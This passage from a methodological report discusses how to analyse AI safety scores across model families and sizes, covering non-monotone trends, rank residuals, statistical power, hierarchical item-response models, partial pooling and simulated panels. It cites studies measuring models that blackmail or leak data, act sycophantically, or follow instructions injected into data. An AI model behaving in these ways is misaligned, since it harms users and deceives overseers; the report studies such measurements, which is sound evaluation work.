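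Adding one solved example to the prompt also changed the trend, making it U-shaped or flat on the four tasks where performance had kept getting worse with size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest organisers' paper, reports the opposite pattern on a task about resisting injected instructions, where models first improved with size and then got worse.

More recent studies have measured safety properties directly. Gao and colleagues give the clearest case, among eight Qwen3 models.

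| Size (billions of parameters) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 30 | 32 | 235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety | 37.1 | 54.1 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 71.0 | 76.4 | 69.8 | 54.0 |

The Spearman correlation between safety and size is 0.43 over all eight models and 0.89 without the largest. The largest model's drop in safety is too big to come from the choice of test questions. The share of answers with no explicit refusal rose from 30% in the 30-billion model to 80% in the largest. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to an "always-help" tendency that appears beyond a certain capacity. But the evidence for a downturn comes almost entirely from one model, and the even larger DeepSeek-R1 is the safest in its series. Something specific to how Qwen trained its largest model would explain the data equally well.

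Other reported turns are weaker:

- *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tests four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, as sub-agents that inherit context which may be out of date. Inheriting it did significant net harm only to the 1.7-billion model, at −0.19 (95% interval −0.25 to −0.12). When the task difficulty changed, the 0.6-billion model also had a range in which it was harmed, so the turn has no fixed place on the capability scale.
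- In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers for four Gemma-3 models, from the smallest to the largest, was 6.2%, 8.6%, 15.6% and 14.5%. The final dip is about one percentage point.
- In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks that hide instructions in data succeeded against Qwen-2.5 47.0% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 42.5% at 14 billion. The larger model ran in a compressed form, and with 480 prompts the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate on ordinary tasks, had a rate of 27.1%, so the difference between families was much larger than the turn.

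A single change of direction in the safety scores of four models is weak evidence of a real pattern, because it often happens by chance. Four unrelated scores can come in 24 orders. Six fall and then rise, and six rise and then fall, so half of all random series have exactly one turn. More test questions don't change this, because the differences between the models may be real but unrelated to size.

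A change in training methods between model generations can also make safety scores appear to curve with capability. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the larger Gemini model, Pro, was more sycophantic than the smaller one, Flash, in generation 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly less so in generation 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53). If capability rises in the order Flash 2.5, Pro 2.5, Flash 3.0 and Pro 3.0, sycophancy rises and then falls. A change in Google's training methods between generations could also produce this pattern, and the paper suggests such a change as a partial explanation but can't confirm it.

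### Testing the remedies

Plotting every model, with a colour for each family, takes almost no effort and should come first. In Wang and colleagues' enlarged panel, models with a capability average above 0.4 scored anywhere from 0.01 to 1.00 on avoiding blackmail or leaking. The overall correlation of −0.16 does not show that spread.

Rank residuals, which Wang and colleagues use, remove any steady curve as long as no scores are tied. They don't remove a floor. In the eight-model example, the weakest model is still 1.08 places safer than expected and the fourth is 1.56 places less safe. Rank residuals have no effect on a symmetrical turn. In the U-shaped example, the fitted slope on the ranks is zero, so the residuals are the safety ranks minus their mean, and two tests with that shape would have an adjusted correlation of 1.

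**Logit scales** replace a proportion p with ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and can straighten an S-shaped curve. The logit is infinite for a model that refuses everything, so analysts usually add half a refusal and half a non-refusal to the counts. On a test with 50 prompts, going from 25 refusals to 26 then adds 0.08, while going from 49 to 50 adds 1.12, so one chance refusal near 100% changes the score about 14 times as much as one near 50%. The transformation preserves ranks, so it can't affect a Spearman correlation.

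**Monotone regression** finds the never-falling series closest to the data by averaging neighbours that are out of order. It fits the eight-model example perfectly. For the five invented models of the first section, whose safety scores were 40, 54, 49, 70 and 62, it gives 40, 51.5, 51.5, 66 and 66. The weakest model's residual is 0, and it would be 0 for any score up to 51.5, so the method can't identify the weakest model as unusually unsafe or, for the same reason, the strongest as unusually safe. It also assumes that safety never starts to fall as capability rises.

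Splines and parabolas can fit a relationship that changes direction, but they can also show a change that isn't in the data. A parabola fitted to the eight-model example reaches its lowest point at capability 2, although safety never falls as capability rises. To claim a change of direction, an analyst needs evidence that safety falls on one side of the turning point and rises on the other, not just a statistically significant curved term.

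A spline joins several pieces at points called knots, and each knot adds at least one number to estimate. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) covers simulated groups of agents in 16 languages rather than a panel of models, but it shows how a threshold seen in early data can disappear. In the pilot data, the effect of adding safety-aligned agents seemed to jump beyond some proportion. On the full data, the difference in AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, between a line with one knot and a straight line was 1.5 for one outcome and −1.9 for the other, too small to clearly favour either.

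If an analyst splits a panel of 26 models into weaker and stronger halves instead of fitting a curve, each half has only 13 models. The analyst would have 80% power to detect a difference between the halves only if the correlation went from about +0.55 to −0.55. Each half also covers a narrower range of capability, which shrinks both correlations. Choosing the cut after looking at the plot makes a chance difference more likely.

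### Why 25 models can rarely identify a curve

The chance of finding a bend depends mainly on how much safety varies for reasons other than capability. The table gives the approximate power of a test for a curved term at the 5% level, using the eight-model example with three or five models at each capability level.

| Standard deviation of the other variation | Pearson correlation of safety and capability | Power with 24 models | Power with 40 models |
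|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 98% | over 99% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 63% | 87% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 22% | 36% |

So about 25 models are enough to detect a pronounced bend when capability predicts safety closely. In Wang and colleagues' enlarged panel, capability explains very little of the variation in either safety score, so a bend of ordinary size would almost certainly go undetected.

A curve is even harder to tell from a difference between families. If a panel consists of one weak, one middling and one strong family, a parabola can pass exactly through the three family averages, whatever they are. Ren and colleagues' panel has eight families, and each quantity that an analyst lets differ between them leaves fewer degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, for judging the fit.

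| What the analyst fits | Numbers to estimate | Left over from 26 models |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 24 |
| One parabola | 3 | 23 |
| One slope, a separate level for each family | 9 | 17 |
| One curve, a separate level for each family | 10 | 16 |
| A separate line for each family | 16 | 10 |
| A separate parabola for each family | 24 | 2 |

The last two rows are too optimistic, because one family has only a single model, too few to fit a line, and four have fewer than three, too few to fit a parabola. Two other families have exactly three models, so a parabola will pass through all their points whether or not the true relationship is curved. Only Qwen, with eight models, and Llama, with five, have enough to test whether a parabola is right. A series of model sizes from one developer gives the cleanest test for a curve, since the training stays roughly the same. But a series rarely has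 more than eight models, and the result applies only to that developer.

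## Can a hierarchical model repair these problems?

A hierarchical model can account for noisy scores and for models that share a developer in a single analysis. It describes in several layers how test answers arise and estimates all the layers together. But it can't make up for model families or tests that are missing from the data, and because published panels include so few developers, some of its results depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

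### The layers

The lowest layer describes single test questions, or items. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams:

logit P(x_ij = 1) = a_j × (θ_i − b_j)

Here x_ij is 1 if language model i gives the correct or safe answer to item j, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The difficulty b_j is the ability at which a language model has an even chance of passing the item, and the discrimination a_j is how sharply that chance rises with ability. The ability θ_i is the language model's true capability C_i for capability items and its true safety S_i for safety items.

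The next two layers split each true score into an overall average, a deviation that the whole family shares, and a deviation of the single model:

C_i = μ_C + F_C + M_C
S_i = μ_S + F_S + M_S

The family deviations F_C and F_S follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations τ_C and τ_S and a correlation ρ_between. The model deviations M_C and M_S follow another, with standard deviations σ_C and σ_S and a correlation ρ_within. These two correlations are the ones between and within families. Together they give the overall correlation:

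r = (ρ_between × τ_C × τ_S + ρ_within × σ_C × σ_S) / √((τ_C² + σ_C²) × (τ_S² + σ_S²))

This is the weighted sum from the section on developers, applied to true scores.

The two upper layers of the hierarchical model have only eight parameters: two averages, four standard deviations and two correlations. Fitting a separate line to each of the eight families in the panel of Ren and colleagues takes 16. The hierarchical model uses fewer because it assumes that the within-family correlation is the same in every family and that the family averages follow a normal distribution. An analyst who doubts the first assumption can let the slope of safety on capability vary between families, which adds parameters.

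Analysts usually fit hierarchical models with Bayesian methods. They choose a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right.

### What the item layer does about noise

Suppose one model refuses 45 of 50 harmful prompts and another refuses 450 of 500. If all the prompts are equally hard, both have a safety score of 2.20 on the logit scale, but the standard error is 0.47 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. A correlation of refusal rates treats both rates as equally precise, while the hierarchical model accounts for the range of true scores consistent with each model's answers. Since ρ_within and ρ_between are correlations between true scores, item noise doesn't shrink them, and the analyst doesn't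 have to correct them for unreliability afterwards. Uncertainty about the true scores widens the credible intervals for these correlations.

A hierarchical model can repair these problems only if the analyst fits all its layers together. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that estimated abilities rank models almost exactly as raw safety scores do (Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 1.00), so replacing the raw scores with these estimates would barely change a rank correlation. The paper also reports that abilities separate models whose scores are near the ceiling. On one test, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, and their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But the information an item provides about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing. This is about 250 times smaller at P = 0.999 than at P = 0.5, so the highest ability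 estimates are also the least certain.

A small panel also gives poor estimates of the item parameters. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half were as discriminating in the other. Without priors, these items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of refusing harmful requests. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. Estimates from a panel of 26 models would depend much more on the priors.

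*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, points out that a statistical model for graded scores keeps more detail than pass or fail but adds thresholds to every item, all of which must be estimated from the same small pool of AI models.

A single true safety score may also be too simple. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in their models' abilities and three factors explained 77%, though they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. They call the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness. A hierarchical model with these three safety scores and one capability score has 12 correlations, six at each of its two levels.

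The item layer accounts only for the noise from single answers. If a harness raises all of a model's scores, the estimated true score rises with them. Removing that effect requires another term and data in which the effect varies. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) does this for languages. Each model has a base level of safety and a deviation for each language, and each prompt can be unusually hard in a particular language. A prior pulls most of these prompt-language effects close to zero, and 40 prompts that behave alike in every language fix the scale. An analyst could treat harnesses the same way, but only after running at least some models in more than one harness.

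A hierarchical model can also include language models that lack some scores, so an analyst needn't drop those without an AgentHarm result. This is safe only if, given the other scores, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on its value. That condition probably fails for weak agents that can't produce valid tool calls.

### Partial pooling by hand

When a family has little data, a hierarchical model moves its estimate towards the average of all families. This is partial pooling. If the common average is 0 on the Fisher scale, the calculation for a correlation is

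pooled z = z × τ² / (τ² + v)

where z is the family's transformed correlation, v is its sampling variance, about 1/(n − 3) for n models, and τ² is the variance of the true values between families.

Take the within-developer correlations between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking that Wang and colleagues reported, and assume τ² = 0.1.

- **OpenAI** has a correlation of +0.59 from eight models. Its z is 0.678 and v is 0.2, so the weight is 0.1/0.3, or one third. The pooled z is 0.226, which converts back to +0.22.
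- **Qwen** has −0.90 from five models. Its z is −1.472 and v is 0.5, so the weight is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. The pooled z is −0.245, which converts back to −0.24.

Pooling reduces the gap between the two developers from 1.49 to 0.46 and narrows the 95% interval for OpenAI from [−0.20, 0.91] to [−0.27, 0.62].

Mistral's correlation of −1.00, from four models, has an infinite Fisher transform, which makes the pooled value infinite however small Mistral's weight is. Replacing −1.00 with −0.99 gives a pooled value of −0.24, and replacing it with −0.999 gives −0.33, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice. The approximation v = 1/(n − 3) is also crude for four or five models. Fitting the hierarchical model to the scores themselves avoids both problems. Four models can rank in exactly opposite orders on safety and capability by chance, so the data favour a negative correlation without requiring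 a perfect one. The scores also show how far apart the models are, which the published correlation leaves out.

### Family layers in published analyses

Linguists have the same difficulty, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, compared a correlation that ignores language families with a hierarchical model that has the two upper layers described above. One analysis of 422 languages tested whether languages that use prefixes also tend to use prepositions. Adding families improved the fit by a log Bayes factor of about 170, which means the data are about e¹⁷⁰ times as probable under the hierarchical model.

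Another analysis compared the number of speakers with the number of distinct speech sounds in 1,182 languages. Here the two layers produced very different results.

| Correlation | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All languages, families ignored | +0.39 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Between families | +0.58 | 0.41 to 0.73 |
| Within families | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |

Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably connected to geography, produces the correlation between families. The overall correlation calculated from his estimates is about 0.30 rather than 0.39, probably because the hierarchical model gives large families less weight.

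Even hundreds of cases may not be enough to estimate both correlations precisely. In the study of prefixes, each language contributed only two coarse categories, and the within-family correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98.

For language models, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, fitted family effects to a test of knowledge in 91 languages. Their question was whether larger models close the gap between answers in English and in the original language. They used 22 open models from six families and only the questions whose answers don't depend on a region:

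logit P = β₀ + b₀ + u + v + (β₁ + b₁) × log(size) + β₂ × c + β₃ × c × log(size)

In this equation, b₀ and b₁ are the family's own intercept and slope, u is a language effect, and v is an item effect. c is 1 for a question in its original language and 0 for the English version. The average slope on size, β₁, was 0.43 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.73). β₃ was 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.45), so the gap between languages did not clearly narrow with size.

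The family slopes ranged from 0.08 for Apertus, with two models, to 0.57 for Gemma, with six. If the logarithms are natural, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for Apertus and 3.7 for Gemma. So scaling seems to help some families much more than others.

However, the equation has no term for individual language models. It treats thousands of answers from two Apertus models as thousands of pieces of evidence about the Apertus family, so partial pooling has little effect. The two models' published average accuracies alone imply a slope of roughly 0.03, and the fitted slope of 0.08 is still far below those of the other families. A safety analysis using the same equation would probably be too confident about each family, so it should include the model deviations M_C and M_S.

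### Eight families and two priors

The pooling example assumed a variance of 0.1. A hierarchical model estimates this variance, but a handful of developers provide little information about it. For the five developers in Wang and colleagues' table whose correlations have a finite transform, with the common average kept at 0, the best-fitting standard deviation of the true values between developers is about 0.6. The data would be half as probable if the developers did not differ at all as they are under this best fit, which is very weak evidence of a difference.

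The result therefore depends largely on the prior. The table uses two half-normal priors for the standard deviation between developers. A half-normal distribution is the right half of a bell curve, and a larger scale allows larger differences.

| Assumption about the standard deviation between developers | Estimated standard deviation | OpenAI (published +0.59) | Qwen (published −0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
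| Fixed at 0.32 (variance 0.1) | none | +0.22 | −0.24 |
| Half-normal prior with scale 0.3 | 0.28 | +0.19 | −0.22 |
| Half-normal prior with scale 1 | 0.65 | +0.37 | −0.54 |

The two priors have averages of 0.24 and 0.80, and the estimates, 0.28 and 0.65, stay close to those averages. Both priors are defensible, so an analyst who reports only one row could make the developers look nearly alike or clearly different. A paper should show results under at least two priors.

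The between-family correlation is just as hard to estimate. Even if the analyst knew the true average capability and safety of every family and found a correlation of 0.50 between them, the 95% interval would run from −0.32 to 0.89 with eight families and from −0.10 to 0.83 with 12. Adding more models from the same families would not narrow these intervals. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, even if the number of models in each stays the same. They used 170 families to estimate the six correlations among four skills.

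### What the family labels leave out

Cai and colleagues sorted 285 models into 170 families because they count a base model and its fine-tuned version as different families, on the grounds that the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Coding by developer would give far fewer families. Neither choice is right in general, because a chat model inherits its knowledge from its base model but safety training may have changed its behaviour completely. They call their families a "working grouping" and not a random sample of all possible families.

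Family labels also treat all members of a family as equally close, so that, as Jäger notes, Spanish is as closely related to Portuguese as to Greek. He replaced the layer of independent languages with a family tree in which languages that separated recently are more alike, and the fit improved again, by log Bayes factors of about 27 and 133 in the two studies. In the study of prefixes, the within-family correlation had been very uncertain, and the estimate with the tree was 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62.

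A hierarchical model can give a distilled model a mixture of the deviations of the two families it is related to. For example, the DeepSeek model built on a Qwen base could get half of the DeepSeek deviation and half of the Qwen deviation. One or two such models are too few to estimate the shares, so the analyst has to assume them and check whether other shares change the result.

Adding layers to a hierarchical model doesn't correct for an ability that no test measures, and neither do SIMEX or instruments. If the capability items leave out skill at using tools, that skill becomes part of M_S, F_S and the correlations.

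A hierarchical model also cannot describe developers unlike those in the panel. It produces an interval for a new family by drawing from the fitted distribution, which assumes that the new developer comes from the same population as the others. A new training method could make that assumption false, and the old scores would not show it.

### Compared with the cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole developers, needs fewer assumptions but answers fewer questions.

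| | Cluster bootstrap | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | families are independent and represent the population of interest | the same, plus the shapes of the distributions and the priors |
| Data | one score per model and test, and family labels | the same, plus answers to single items for the lowest layer |
| Noise in the scores | remains in the correlation | removed, as far as the items reveal it |
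| Results | an interval for any statistic | separate correlations within and between families, and an estimate for each family |
| With about eight families | interval depends on which families drop out of a resample | interval depends on the prior |
| One model per family | becomes the ordinary bootstrap | can't separate the two correlations |

For one overall correlation from a table of published scores, the cluster bootstrap is usually enough, and readers can check it easily. The hierarchical model is worth the extra work when an analyst has item-level answers or needs to know whether a correlation holds within families. Running both is an easy test. If the intervals differ a lot, the result depends on the assumptions of one method, and the analyst should find out which.

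### Testing a method on simulated panels

Nobody knows the true correlation in a real panel, but an analyst can simulate panels in which it is known.

1. Choose true values for ρ_within, ρ_between and the standard deviations, and use the family sizes of the real panel, such as 8, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1.
2. Draw the family deviations, then the model deviations, then the answers to the items.
3. Apply the method and record whether its 95% interval contains the true correlation.
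4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of intervals that contain the true value then has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

The design effects from the section on developers can be used to check the simulation. If a method ignores families, its intervals should contain the true value about 91% of the time when the design effect is 1.31, and about 81% of the time when it is 2.24. If the simulated shares are very different, the code probably has an error.

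A hierarchical model's intervals are right on average over the correlations its prior expects, but they can be wrong for a particular one. In the pooling example with τ² = 0.1, the intervals contain the truth 95% of the time across all families, but only about 64% of the time for a family of eight AI models whose true correlation is 0.59, because pooling pulls the estimate too far towards zero. The analyst should therefore also fix the true correlations at unusual values and count how often the intervals contain them.

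The analyst should also simulate panels that violate the method's assumptions. The simulation can include a family whose models are distilled from another family's, make the relation between capability and safety nonlinear, or make safety depend on a skill that no item tests. In the last case, both the cluster bootstrap and the hierarchical model will often give narrow intervals around the wrong value, and the simulation shows how strongly safety must depend on the untested skill before this happens.
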